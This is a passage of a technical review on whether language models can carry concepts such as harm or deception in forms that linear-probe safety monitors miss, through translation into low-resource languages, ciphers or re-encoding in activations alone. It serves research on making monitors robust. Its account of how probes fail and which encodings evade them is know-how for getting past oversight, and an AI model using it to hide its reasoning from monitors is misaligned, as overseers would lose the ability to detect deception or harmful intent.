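# Whether a language model can encode a concept so that a linear probe does not detect it

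## What a linear probe reads, and four ways it can stay quiet

A linear probe is a small classifier that reads the internal computations of a language model and estimates whether a given concept is present in them. Researchers train probes to detect deception, harmful requests and factual errors while a model processes text. A few hundred labelled examples are enough to train a probe, and each use takes a single matrix multiplication (Tsatsos, 2026, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*). Google also uses probes to detect misuse in user-facing versions of its Gemini models, drawing on research cited in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026).

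A probe works as a monitor only if the model represents a concept in much the same way each time it occurs. But the same harmful request can be written in English, in Yoruba, in a cipher or as a hint, and a model can reason about deceiving someone without producing the word "deceive". Re-encoding means carrying the same concept in a different form, either in the text or only in the model's internal numbers. The question is whether re-encoding can keep a probe's score low while the model still uses the concept.

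### Activations, layers and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. That list passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from the list and adds the result to it. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value for one token after one layer is called an activation.

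An activation is also a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. That space has 3,584 dimensions for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B, two of the models Tsatsos studied. Layers move information between tokens, so the activation at the end of a sentence can hold information about the whole sentence. Anyone building a probe must therefore choose a layer and a token position. Tsatsos averaged activations over the last eight tokens of each prompt and picked the layer that best separated the training examples. For Llama-3.1-8B, the chosen layer ranged from 12 to 23, depending on which examples were in the training set.

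### How the probe computes a score

The probe turns an activation *h* into one number, the score *s*:

*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*

Here *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation *h*, and *b* is a constant. The dot product *w* · *h* multiplies each number by its weight and sums the results. If *w* has length 1, the dot product is the distance of the activation along the direction of *w*. The monitor raises a flag when the score *s* reaches a threshold.

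Changing an activation at right angles to *w* does not change the probe's score, and most of an activation lies at right angles to *w*. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that, across five tasks, a direction separating true from false statements accounted for between 0.49% and 17.01% of the variation in activations. The rest leaves room for information that a probe along that direction would miss, but much of it has nothing to do with truth, so the figures do not show that anything is hidden there.

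There are two usual ways to find *w*. The simpler one is the difference of means. The researcher collects activations from examples with the concept and from examples without it, averages each group, and subtracts:

*w* = *μ*⁺ − *μ*⁻

The threshold can then be halfway between the two groups' average scores. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses this threshold, with 5,000 examples of each kind per concept.

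The other method, logistic regression, passes the score through a curve that turns it into a probability between 0 and 1, then adjusts *w* and *b* until those probabilities fit the labels as well as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), the difference of means depends only on the centres of the two groups, while logistic regression uses every training example and can separate the groups better when their centres are a poor guide.

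That extra fit can turn *w* away from the direction along which the model represents the concept. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, describe a hypothetical model that represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another, where the two directions are not at right angles. Logistic regression will tilt *w* away from the truth direction to reduce interference from the unrelated feature, which helps on data like the training data. In practice the two methods often perform alike. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes to detect wrong medical answers, then changed the writing style, and found that the two methods held up about equally well.

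### Thresholds, recall and AUROC

Recall is the share of inputs with the concept that the monitor flags. The false-positive rate is the share of inputs without the concept that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Operators usually choose the threshold based on how many false alarms they can tolerate, because harmless inputs far outnumber harmful ones. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a monitor on 10,000 harmless messages produces about 100 false alarms.

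AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random example with the concept above a random example without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't require a threshold.

Probes with similar AUROCs can differ widely in recall at a low false-positive rate. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, tested deception probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in settings such as concealed insider trading. AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999, and with a threshold set for 1% false positives on unrelated chat, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification by tool-using agents, but that probe caught 56.8% of the positive cases at a false-positive rate of 2%, and 18.9% at 1%.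 At such strict thresholds, recall depends on the few harmless inputs with the highest scores, and AUROC gives those inputs no special weight.

### A worked example in two dimensions

In an example with two dimensions instead of 4,096, *w* points along the horizontal axis with length 1, *b* is 0 and the threshold is 1. An ordinary input without the concept sits at the origin and scores 0. When the concept is present in the form the researcher trained the probe on, the model adds a vector of length 2 along *w*, so the score is 2 and the monitor flags the input.

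In attenuation, the concept keeps its direction but its signal is weaker. At 40% strength, the vector has length 0.8 and the score is 0.8, so the probe does not flag the concept. The same is true at any strength below half.

Rotation means that the model carries the concept along a direction at an angle *θ* to *w*. The vector keeps its full length of 2, but the probe reads only the component along *w*, which is 2 cos *θ*. At 35 degrees the score is 1.64 and the monitor still flags the vector, but at 70 degrees the score is 0.68 and the monitor misses it. The score reaches the threshold of 1 at 60 degrees, so a modest rotation alone does not prevent detection. Reducing the vector to 70% strength or rotating it by 50 degrees would each leave the score above 1, but doing both lowers it to 0.9.

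Offset means that a change of input type shifts every score by the same amount. Suppose all inputs of a new type score 1.5 lower than usual, with or without the concept. An input with the concept now scores 0.5, so the probe misses it, and one without the concept scores −1.5. The input with the concept still scores 2 higher, so the miss is due entirely to where the threshold is set.

Absence means that the model has not computed the concept at all. The score is 0, and it is the correct score.

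Real scores vary around their averages, so the last two columns of the table give the scores in each group a normal (bell-curve) distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. AUROC is then Φ(*d*/√2), where *d* is the gap between the group averages in standard deviations and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. AUROC here compares inputs with and without the concept within the same input type.

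| Case | Activation | Average score | Flag at threshold 1 | AUROC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original form | (2, 0) | 2 | yes | 0.998 | 98% |
| Attenuation to 40% | (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | no | 0.87 | 34% |
| Rotation by 35° | (1.64, 1.15) | 1.64 | yes | 0.99 | 90% |
| Rotation by 70° | (0.68, 1.88) | 0.68 | no | 0.83 | 26% |
| Offset of −1.5 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | no | 0.998 | 16% |
| Absence | (0, 0) | 0 | no | 0.50 | 2% |

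In the offset row, the AUROC matches that of the original form, but the monitor misses five out of six cases. In the absence row, recall equals the false-positive rate because the monitor flags cases only by chance.

### The same faults in real models

Attenuation appears to occur when the prompt's language changes. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) computed the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless prompts in each of 14 languages, and the directions were roughly parallel. But the two groups of prompts were less clearly separated outside English. On a standard measure of how cleanly two groups cluster, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.50 for English and 0.22 for German. This measure uses the whole activation, so it is indirect evidence about the signal along any one direction.

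The clearest measurements of rotation come from keeping the prompts and changing the model. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them to versions of those models that developers had trained further. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, and AUROC on the main test set changed by −0.011 to +0.027. For the versions with the largest turns, the cosine rule predicts that the probe keeps 82–86% of the available separation. It kept 88–98%, so some of the turn was probably in directions that do not affect the score.

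Larger rotations occur without any retraining. In the middle layers of LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements about the locations of cities separate along one axis, while the same statements with "not" inserted separate along an axis at roughly right angles to it. A probe trained on the first set would detect almost no difference between true and false statements in the second at that layer. In later layers the two axes line up. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model represents two features, truth and a looser "close association" between a city and a country. Close association goes with truth in the plain statements and with falsehood in the negated ones. If this explanation is right, the truth direction need not have moved, and an apparent rotation of one concept can be a change in the mixture of two.

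Offset is well documented, again mostly from changes of model. Shire and Kim kept probes and thresholds fixed while updating the model. When Mistral-7B-Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2, recall fell from 0.738 to 0.365, while AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. Another update moved scores the other way, raising the false-positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12%. The spread of the scores also changed, so these were not pure shifts. Changing the input can have a similar effect. Mishra and colleagues rewrote the same medical facts in four styles, and for one model the best cutoff on a scale from 0 to 1 ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style.

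You cannot tell from a single low score which fault produced it. In the two-dimensional example, a score of 0.8 could come from a signal at 40% strength, a turn of about 66 degrees, or an offset of −1.2. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, constructed artificial scores with known faults. A pure shift left AUROC unchanged but cut accuracy at the fixed threshold from 0.735 to 0.550. Refitting the threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift, but only 17–37% of the accuracy lost to attenuation. In the worked example, moving the threshold to −0.5 likewise corrects the offset completely, while moving it to 0.4 for the attenuated signal raises recall to 79% but also raises the false-positive rate to 21%.

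If the concept's direction rotates, the probe needs a new *w*. A researcher can recompute the difference of means on the new form and measure its angle to the old one, but sampling error produces an angle even without rotation. Varshney estimated the same direction from separate halves of one dataset, and the two estimates had a cosine similarity of 0.978–0.994, which corresponds to an apparent rotation of 6 to 12 degrees.

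Refitting can mislead in another way. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested truth probes under 14 variants of the instructions to a model. Probes refitted for each variant had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some instructions had reversed the model's representation of truth. But a single frozen direction scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14 variants, so most of the apparent change came from the refitted probes.

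### Where re-encoding can happen

Re-encoding can happen in the text the model reads. A user can translate a request, encipher it or express it as a metaphor, and the model has to recover the meaning before any activation can reflect it.

It can also happen in the text the model writes, for instance when the model states a plan in another language or in a euphemism. Writing works much like reading here, because the model takes each token it writes as input for the next. *AgentDecept* relies on this similarity. Its probes scored GLM-4.7-Flash while it read transcripts of agents running on Gemini.

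Last, the concept can be hidden in the activations alone. The input and output text both look ordinary, and the model represents the concept along a direction other than the probed one. This case would worry the operator of a monitor most, because a person reading the text would not notice anything either.

There is far more evidence on reading and writing than on activations alone. When the new form is in the text, a researcher can compose it, knows what it means and can label it. A concept that exists only in the activations has no such label, and researchers need a separate experiment to show that it is there.

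### Two conditions for a true case

A concept escapes a linear probe only if the probe stays quiet while the model still uses the concept. The probe is quiet when its score stays below the threshold the monitor uses, and the model uses the concept when its later computation or output depends on it.

Probes that fail to detect a concept are easy to find. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for five deception probes on examples unlike their training data. AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.72. At a 1% false positive rate, recall ranged from 1.8% to 7.5%, so every probe missed more than nine in ten deceptive examples. Part of the reason may be that a single direction does not fully capture a concept such as deception. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.61–0.80 for a single direction.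 A low score on re-encoded input therefore means little unless the same probe, at the same threshold, detects the concept in its plain form.

It is harder to establish that the model still uses the concept, which is the condition that rules out absence. Sometimes the model's behaviour is enough, as when it gives a correct answer that it could not have reached without the concept. A stricter test changes the activations directly. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and asked whether it was true. They then replaced selected activations with those from a run in which the city was Toronto, and measured how far the output probabilities shifted from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Replacing activations at the end of the statement had a strong effect, which is evidence that the model used them to judge the statement. The same kind of test can show whether a model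 still uses a re-encoded concept, although its later layers may also be unable to use a form too unusual for a probe to detect.

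## The same concept in another language

Translation is the simplest form of re-encoding. A sentence and its translation have the same meaning but almost entirely different tokens, and researchers can easily translate a labelled test set. A probe trained on English should also work on Russian or Hindi if the model converts every language into one internal form, but it should fail on them if the model keeps a separate form for each language.

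### Shared middle layers

Some evidence for a common form comes from Llama-2, a family of models whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave these models prompts with one obvious next word. A typical prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as "fleur" (flower), for the model to translate. The researchers followed the computation with the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an activation from an earlier layer to get probabilities for the next word.

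In the first half of the layers, neither the correct Chinese word nor its English equivalent had any noticeable probability. Around the middle, the probability of the English word "flower" rose sharply. The Chinese word later became more probable than the English one, and its probability spiked in the last five layers. The pattern held for models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and the results for German, French and Russian were similar.

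Wendler and colleagues propose that the model's middle layers work in a "concept space" that is partly at right angles to the directions for particular words and lies closer to English than to other languages. They argue for this over the view that the model translates into English, processes the text there and translates back. The logit lens can only return words from the model's vocabulary, so it would show a concept that belonged to no language as whichever word lay nearest.

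Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, tested the idea on ordinary text and on more models. They hypothesized that a model places inputs with similar meanings near one another, whatever language they are in. They took 5,260 English sentences with professional Chinese translations and computed the cosine similarity between the last-token activations of each pair. They subtracted the average similarity of mismatched pairs, because any two activations from the same layer can be similar. Translations remained more similar than unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers.

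They also ran the logit lens on 1,000 passages from Chinese Wikipedia. In Llama-3, the English translation of the next word was more probable than the Chinese word itself from about layer 17 to layer 31.

The middle layers of Baichuan-2, which was trained mainly on Chinese text, leaned towards Chinese even when the input was English. The common form therefore seems to lean towards whichever language dominated training. BLOOM, which was trained on a more balanced mix of languages, showed no clear inner language, and the logit lens mostly returned symbols without an obvious meaning. BLOOM's representations of translations were still closer together than those of unrelated sentences, so a model can evidently share meaning across languages without passing through any one of them.

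### From shared meaning to a probe's score

These results concern whole sentences, and they are relative: a translation is closer to the original than an unrelated sentence is. A probe depends on something more specific. Suppose that in language *L* the average activation for harmless text is *o*_L, and that harmful content adds a vector of length *a*_L at an angle *θ*_L to the direction *w* of an English-trained probe. If *w* has length 1, the average scores are:

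harmless text: *w* · *o*_L + *b*

harmful text: *w* · *o*_L + *a*_L cos *θ*_L + *b*

Harm is a small part of what an activation represents. A translated sentence's activation could therefore stay close to the original's overall even if *a*_L shrank (attenuation) or *θ*_L grew (rotation). A change in *w* · *o*_L between languages is an offset.

Three measurements would distinguish the four faults.

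| Fault in the new language | AUROC of the English probe | AUROC of a probe retrained in the new language | Angle between the two directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attenuation | lower | lower | small |
| Rotation | lower | unchanged | large |
| Offset | unchanged | unchanged | small |
| Absence | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | close to 90° |

In the last entry, the model computes nothing about harm, so the difference of means consists of sampling error and accidental differences between the two sets of prompts. Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. With 4,096 dimensions, their cosine is typically within about 0.016 of zero. A right angle alone therefore cannot distinguish rotation from absence. Most studies report only one or two of the three measurements, which limits what can be concluded from them.

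### A lie probe with perfect transfer

The best transfer result comes from a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained a probe on it to distinguish lies from honest answers about capital cities, using only English prompts. Without retraining, the probe reached an AUROC of 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. The lie prompts were longer than the honest ones, so Nyoma padded the honest prompts with neutral filler to match, raising their average length from 42.8 tokens to 72.9. The AUROC stayed at 1.000.

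Nyoma computed the cosine similarity between each activation and the activations for 48 fixed English prompts, then gave the probe those 48 numbers instead of the raw activation. Each similarity is a dot product with the activation scaled to length 1, so a weighted sum of them is a projection of the scaled activation onto one direction. The probe is therefore still linear, but the scaling removes differences in length between activations.

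The test covers only one model, one topic and lies that the model told on instruction. All of the lie prompts and none of the honest ones asked the model to play a fiction game, so a probe that detected "this is a fiction game" in any language would also score 1.000. Padding the prompts to equal length does not remove this difference. The result does establish that something about the lie prompts has much the same direction in all five languages. AUROC does not depend on offsets, so the result does not show that one threshold would work in all of them.

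Nyoma's other experiments make the fiction-game explanation more plausible. He also elicited lies with a bluffing game, in which the model had to make the user believe something false. When he trained a probe on one kind of lie and tested it on the other, the mean AUROC was 0.873 within a model family and 0.821 when the family changed as well. Changing the instructions seems to have lowered the AUROC more than changing the language did, though the two experiments used different facts and models. A pure offset cannot explain the drop to 0.873. Either attenuation or rotation could, and Nyoma's AUROCs do not distinguish them.

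The padding itself can also impair transfer. With padded prompts, transfer from Qwen2.5 to another small model, Phi-3, fell from 0.96 to near 0, meaning the probe ranked nearly every honest answer above nearly every lie. Nyoma found that Phi-3 was unusually sensitive to the filler and left the question open.

### Refusal directions in fourteen languages

Wang and colleagues studied far more languages and a concept closer to what a safety monitor is meant to detect. Their dataset, PolyRefuse, consists of harmful and harmless English prompts and their machine translations into 13 other languages. For each language, they used 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts to compute what they call a refusal direction. These directions were roughly parallel, which suggests that changing the language causes little rotation. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the directions agreed most closely around layer 12 of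 32.

Two choices in the method favour that result. The harmful prompts came from collections written to test safety training, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a general set of instructions. Translation preserves any differences in topic or phrasing between the two sets, so part of the parallel structure may have nothing to do with harm. In each language, Wang and colleagues also removed the harmful prompts that the model was not inclined to refuse. The directions therefore reflect the harmful prompts on which safety training had worked, but a monitor is most needed for those on which it had failed.

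To measure how cleanly harmful and harmless prompts separate, Wang and colleagues used the silhouette score. For a single prompt, let *a* be its average distance to the other prompts in its own group, and *b* its average distance to the prompts in the other group. Then

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

and the silhouette score is the average of *s* over all prompts. It is 1 for tight groups that are far apart, 0 for groups that overlap completely, and negative if prompts tend to lie closer to the wrong group. A harmful prompt that is on average 6 units from other harmful prompts and 8 units from harmless ones has *s* = 0.25.

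Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, extended the dataset to Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language spoken in Russia) and Tajik, which have much less training text, and tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on them. In the table, the scores for that model are Ivanova's and the others are from Wang and colleagues.

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
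|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.496 | 0.389 | 0.306 | 0.356 |
| German | 0.218 | 0.241 | 0.288 | – |
| Chinese | 0.227 | 0.196 | 0.283 | – |
| Thai | 0.241 | 0.214 | 0.276 | – |
| Belarusian | – | – | – | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 0.317 | 0.288 | 0.230 | 0.085 |
| Tajik | – | – | – | 0.065 |
| Bashkir | – | – | – | 0.046 |

English has the highest silhouette score in every model, but the score does not reliably predict how a model behaves. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 3.5% of the harmful prompts in German and 82.9% in Yoruba, although Yoruba has the higher score. Wang and colleagues explain that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact cluster, which raises the score even though the cluster lies close to the harmless one. Scores are also not comparable across models. Yoruba scores 0.288 in one Qwen2.5 model and 0.085 in a larger one.

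A low silhouette score also does not mean that a probe would fail, because dimensions that the probe does not use can lower the score. If the averages of two groups are four standard deviations apart along *w*, the probe's AUROC is 0.998. Adding 49 dimensions with the same spread and no difference between the groups puts two prompts in the same group about 10 standard deviations apart (√100), and two prompts in different groups about 10.8 apart (√116). The silhouette score is then about 0.07, close to the value for Tajik, but the probe's AUROC is still 0.998.

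Wang and colleagues' plots contain a better hint of attenuation. The harmful prompts that the models failed to refuse lay between the harmless prompts and the harmful prompts that they did refuse, as expected if the harm signal were present but weaker. But the plots reduce each activation to two dimensions, so a vector that turned out of the plotted plane would also look shorter. For languages such as German and Chinese, where the separation is weaker but the directions are roughly parallel, attenuation is the best explanation. Proving it would require measuring an English probe's AUROC on each language.

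Wang and colleagues also point out that recognising a prompt as harmful and deciding to refuse it are separate steps in the model, and that the direction they study belongs to the second. A weak signal along this direction could mean that the model recognised the harm but did not act on it.

### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Ivanova found directions parallel to the English one only for Belarusian. The Belarusian separation score was about half the English score, so Belarusian fits the same pattern of attenuation as German. The directions for Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba diverged substantially from the English one. At layer 30, where the English direction worked best, the cosine between the Bashkir and English directions was about −0.01.

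That is a right angle, which could mean that the direction has rotated completely or that it is absent. Ivanova then compared the directions at every layer and at five token positions. The Bashkir direction was closest to the English one around layers 35–40, and the Tajik direction was closest around layers 20–25. If that is right, the model computes something related to refusal in both languages but at different depths, so a probe fixed at layer 30 reads the wrong layer.

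This is weak evidence against absence, because a search over so many layers and positions will find a maximum somewhere, even among unrelated directions. Ivanova reports confidence intervals for the silhouette scores (0.045–0.061 for Bashkir, 0.345–0.377 for English) but not for the peaks. The translations are another weak point. They came from Google's translation service, and Ivanova checked them using Russian, Turkish and Persian, and was least confident about the Bashkir. If a prompt lost its harmful meaning in translation, the model had nothing to detect, and a probe that found nothing would be correct. Rotation, a shift in depth and absence therefore all remain possible for Bashkir and Tajik.

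### Probes retrained in each language

A researcher can rule out that the concept is absent by training a new probe in the new language and checking whether it works. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) did this for harmful requests in 18 languages and three models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B. It matched each of 385 harmful prompts with a harmless prompt of the same structure and similar length, which leaves less room for differences in topic or style than PolyRefuse does. It divided the languages into four groups by how much training text exists in each.

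In the three better-resourced groups, which include Arabic, Hindi and Swahili, the retrained probes had an AUROC of at least 0.85 from the early layers onwards. Performance fell mainly in the group with the least training text, where the AUROC for Yoruba and Zulu approached 0.5 in the late layers of all three models. So the models represent harm in a form that a linear probe can read in most of these languages, and the concept is plausibly absent only in those with the least training text. Even there its absence is not certain, because a linear probe at one token position would also miss a concept stored at another position or in a non-linear form.

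The Swahili results show that separation scores can mislead. In all three models, Swahili's silhouette scores were well below those of the other languages in its group, but a probe trained on Swahili could still detect harm.

Ifebi and colleagues then measured the angle between each language's harm directions and the English ones. They trained more than one probe per language, so they used the smallest angle between any direction spanned by that language's probes and any direction spanned by the English probes. For the best-resourced languages, such as Spanish and Chinese, the angle was between 40 and 65 degrees, depending on the model, so by the cosine rule an English probe would keep 42–77% of the signal. For the least-resourced languages, the angle was about 85 to 90 degrees, and an English probe would keep at most 9%. The angle grows from group to group as resources decrease, but retrained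 probes keep working in all but the least-resourced group. This is the best available evidence that a change of language can cause rotation.

The size of the rotation is less certain. An angle of 40 to 65 degrees for Spanish and Chinese is hard to reconcile with the roughly parallel directions in PolyRefuse. The results probably differ because Wang and colleagues used the difference of means, while Ifebi and colleagues used logistic regression, which can tilt a probe away from the concept direction. With 770 prompts per language and thousands of dimensions, many directions separate the training examples perfectly, so two probes fit to the same concept can point in very different directions. Varshney's check, which compares directions from two halves of the same dataset, would show how much of the angle comes from fitting alone.

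Ifebi and colleagues also tuned a single direction to separate harmful from harmless prompts in English and the other languages at the same time. Along this direction, the average gap between harmful and harmless prompts in the other languages was 62% of the English gap in Aya, 55% in Qwen2.5 and 27% in Llama, and it was near zero for the least-resourced languages. Even a probe designed for several languages would therefore pick up a weaker signal in languages other than English.

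### English probes on four African languages

The most direct way to test a monitor is to train a probe on English and run it unchanged on languages the model knows poorly. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, using 7B and 8B versions of Mistral, Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful prompts, then wrote a second version of each prompt that suited local usage.

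The probes were close to perfect on English prompts. They often gave harmful prompts in Hausa and Twi a low probability of harm, with isolated increases in later layers. These figures are averages over harmful prompts only. If harmless Hausa prompts scored even lower, the probe would still be separating the two groups well, and the problem would be that its scores for Hausa were shifted down. An AUROC for each language would have shown how well the probes separated harmful prompts from harmless ones.

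The geometry is more informative. Oppong and colleagues computed the vector from the average safe prompt to the average harmful one in English (*r*_EN) and in each other language (*r*_L). They report how much of the English vector survives:

retained share = (*r*_EN · *r*_L) / (*r*_EN · *r*_EN)

This share is the length of *r*_L relative to *r*_EN, multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them, so a low share can reflect a shorter vector, a rotated one, or both. Oppong and colleagues also report the cosine, and dividing the share by it gives the relative length. The table lists the relative length for 5 of the 12 combinations of model and language, using literal translations at layer 16.

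| Model and language | Retained share | Angle to English | Length relative to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Swahili | 27.3% | 62° | 59% |
| Qwen2.5, Twi | 8.6% | 82° | 60% |
| Qwen2.5, Amharic | −1.2% | 92° | 28% |
| Llama, Hausa | −1.6% | 92° | 57% |
| Mistral, Swahili | −7.4% | 99° | 50% |

Eleven of the 12 combinations retain less than 10% of the signal, and the exception is Swahili in Llama. The vectors are 28–60% as long as the English vector, so shortening alone would have left at least a quarter of the signal. Most of the loss comes from the angle between them and the English vector. At face value, this is rotation combined with attenuation.

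But the vectors are not directly comparable across languages. The safe English prompts came from a dataset built for prompt safety, the safe Twi text from a collection of translated sentences, and the safe text in the other three languages from general instruction data. The difference between harmful and safe text therefore includes a difference in the kind of text, which varies by language and may account for some of the measured angle.

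The mismatch also weakens a second finding. Within each language, the vectors for literal and localised prompts had a cosine of 0.95 to 0.996, and Oppong and colleagues suggest that the models encode the harmful concept without connecting it to their safety mechanisms. But both vectors start from the same average of safe text, which raises their cosine whether or not the models encode the harmful concept.

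There is good reason to doubt that the models always understood the requests, because native speakers judged their understanding to be weak or mixed in most of these languages. Qwen2.5 mistook a Twi request for Wolof and replied in French. Amharic text breaks into so many tokens that the models produced corrupted script. Oppong and colleagues cite a Swahili reply from Mistral as a case where the model understood a harmful request and complied, but the annotation on that example describes its understanding as failed for one version of the request and limited for the other. For Twi and Amharic, two explanations could fit the probe's failure equally well: the model did not represent the concept, or it represented the concept in a different direction.

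In Llama, the vector from safe to harmful Swahili prompts pointed partly in the English direction, but the harmful prompts had negative projections on that direction. This looks like a downward offset added to a weaker, rotated signal, and a separate threshold for Swahili might recover some of the missed cases. In Mistral, the probe gave harmful Swahili prompts a fairly high probability of harm, although the vector from safe to harmful pointed slightly away from the English one. An upward offset would produce this, but it would also make harmless Swahili messages set off the monitor.

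### How the language itself can move the score

An offset can arise only if something about the language overlaps with the direction that the probe reads. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, looked for such an overlap in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using eight languages. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a long list. At every layer, they picked the five features that best predicted a harmful response and the five that best predicted the prompt's language. They then took the cosine between each harm feature and its nearest language feature, and averaged the five values.

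In the late layers, the average overlap was 0.30 for Llama and 0.34 for Qwen2.5, far more than chance would produce in a space of that size. The highest value was 0.57, for Hindi in Qwen2.5, and English was the least affected language in that model. In Gemma, the overlap was only about 0.1 in most languages. If a probe's direction overlaps with the features for Hindi, switching to Hindi shifts every score, including those of harmless messages. This effect would vary by model and, on these figures, should be smallest in Gemma.

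In the same study, different languages shared their harm features most in the middle layers of Llama and Gemma, but the features predicted harmful responses best in the late layers. A researcher who picks the layer where an English probe performs best may therefore pick one where the languages share fewer of these features. The best layer also depends on the language. For Llama it was layer 19 in English, 26 in Hindi, 28 in German and 31 in Chinese. Ivanova's results for Bashkir and Tajik, from a different model and method, are consistent with this.

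English was the most isolated of the eight languages. In the late layers of Qwen2.5, the harm features for Arabic and Russian had a similarity of 0.68, while no pairing with English exceeded 0.25. This fits poorly with the idea of a common space close to English. One possible reason is that Upadhyaya and Sikdar labelled prompts by the model's response, so a harmful prompt that the model refused counts as harmless. Models refuse more often in English, so the English examples labelled harmful may be an unusual selection. Features that predict compliance also differ from features that represent harm in the prompt, which are the ones an input monitor reads.

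An offset between languages is the easiest of the four faults to check, because it also shifts the probe's scores on harmless text. An operator can compare the probe's average score on ordinary English messages with its average on ordinary Hindi ones, without needing harmful examples in Hindi. Detecting attenuation or rotation requires labelled harmful examples in the new language, which are hard to obtain and verify for languages such as Bashkir or Twi.

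## Ciphers and other encoded text

An enciphered sentence has almost nothing in common with its original, whereas a translated one keeps names, numbers and often some vocabulary. ROT-13, a simple cipher, replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so "water" becomes "jngre". The model splits the new string into different tokens, which carry none of the meaning that "water" acquired in training. If a probe trained on plain English still detects a concept in such text, the model has very probably decoded the text. The main alternative is that the probe is responding to something the cipher leaves unchanged, such as word lengths or punctuation.

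Researchers can also use ciphers to recognise when a probe fails because the model does not encode the concept, a possibility that the studies of Bashkir and Twi could not rule out. They can choose a cipher that a model cannot read, train the model to read it, and compare the probe's scores before and after training.

### How well models read and write ciphers

In *Demystifying Cipher-Following in Large Language Models via Activation Analysis*, Gross, Kaya and colleagues asked four models to write 15 common words in ten ciphers. Half of the 300 prompts gave the English word, and the other half gave only a definition. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and only exact matches counted as correct. GPT-5 got 299 right, Qwen3-8B got 66, Gemma-2-9B got 53 and Llama-3.1-8B got 20. Many of the wrong answers from Gemma and Llama were off by only one or two characters.

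Exact decoding is a demanding standard. *Base64Bench* tested models on Base64, which writes data in 64 printable characters, and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet perfectly decoded strings of about 130 random characters 58% of the time. If errors are independent, that is about 99.6% accuracy per character. A model can also understand a message that it cannot decode exactly. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025), GPT models recovered the gist of text in Atbash, which reverses the alphabet, but often got the exact wording wrong.

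An unknown cipher is much harder for a model to decode than one it has learned. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to rearrange 26 letters, and identifying the one used takes a lot of text. *Rashid* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to undo an unknown letter substitution applied to Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French. The model consistently guessed that the hidden language was English. By default, we should therefore expect that a model does not represent the concepts in text encoded with a cipher it has not learned.

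When a model can write in a cipher, it usually seems to represent the English word first. Gross and colleagues applied the logit lens to prompts that the three smaller models had answered correctly. When Llama wrote "water" in Leetspeak, which swaps some letters for similar-looking digits, the English word appeared around layers 22–24 of 32. The model began to split the word into pieces at layer 28 and produced "w4t3r" only in the last two layers. Qwen followed the same steps in its last five layers. The English word's appearance is unsurprising when the prompt supplied it, but it also appeared in the middle layers when the prompt gave only a definition.

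Gemma was an exception when it wrote Base64. The logit lens showed the encoded characters without first showing the English word. Gemma may have memorised the Base64 forms of these common words, or it may have represented their meaning in a form that the logit lens cannot turn into words.

### A model that reasons in ROT-13

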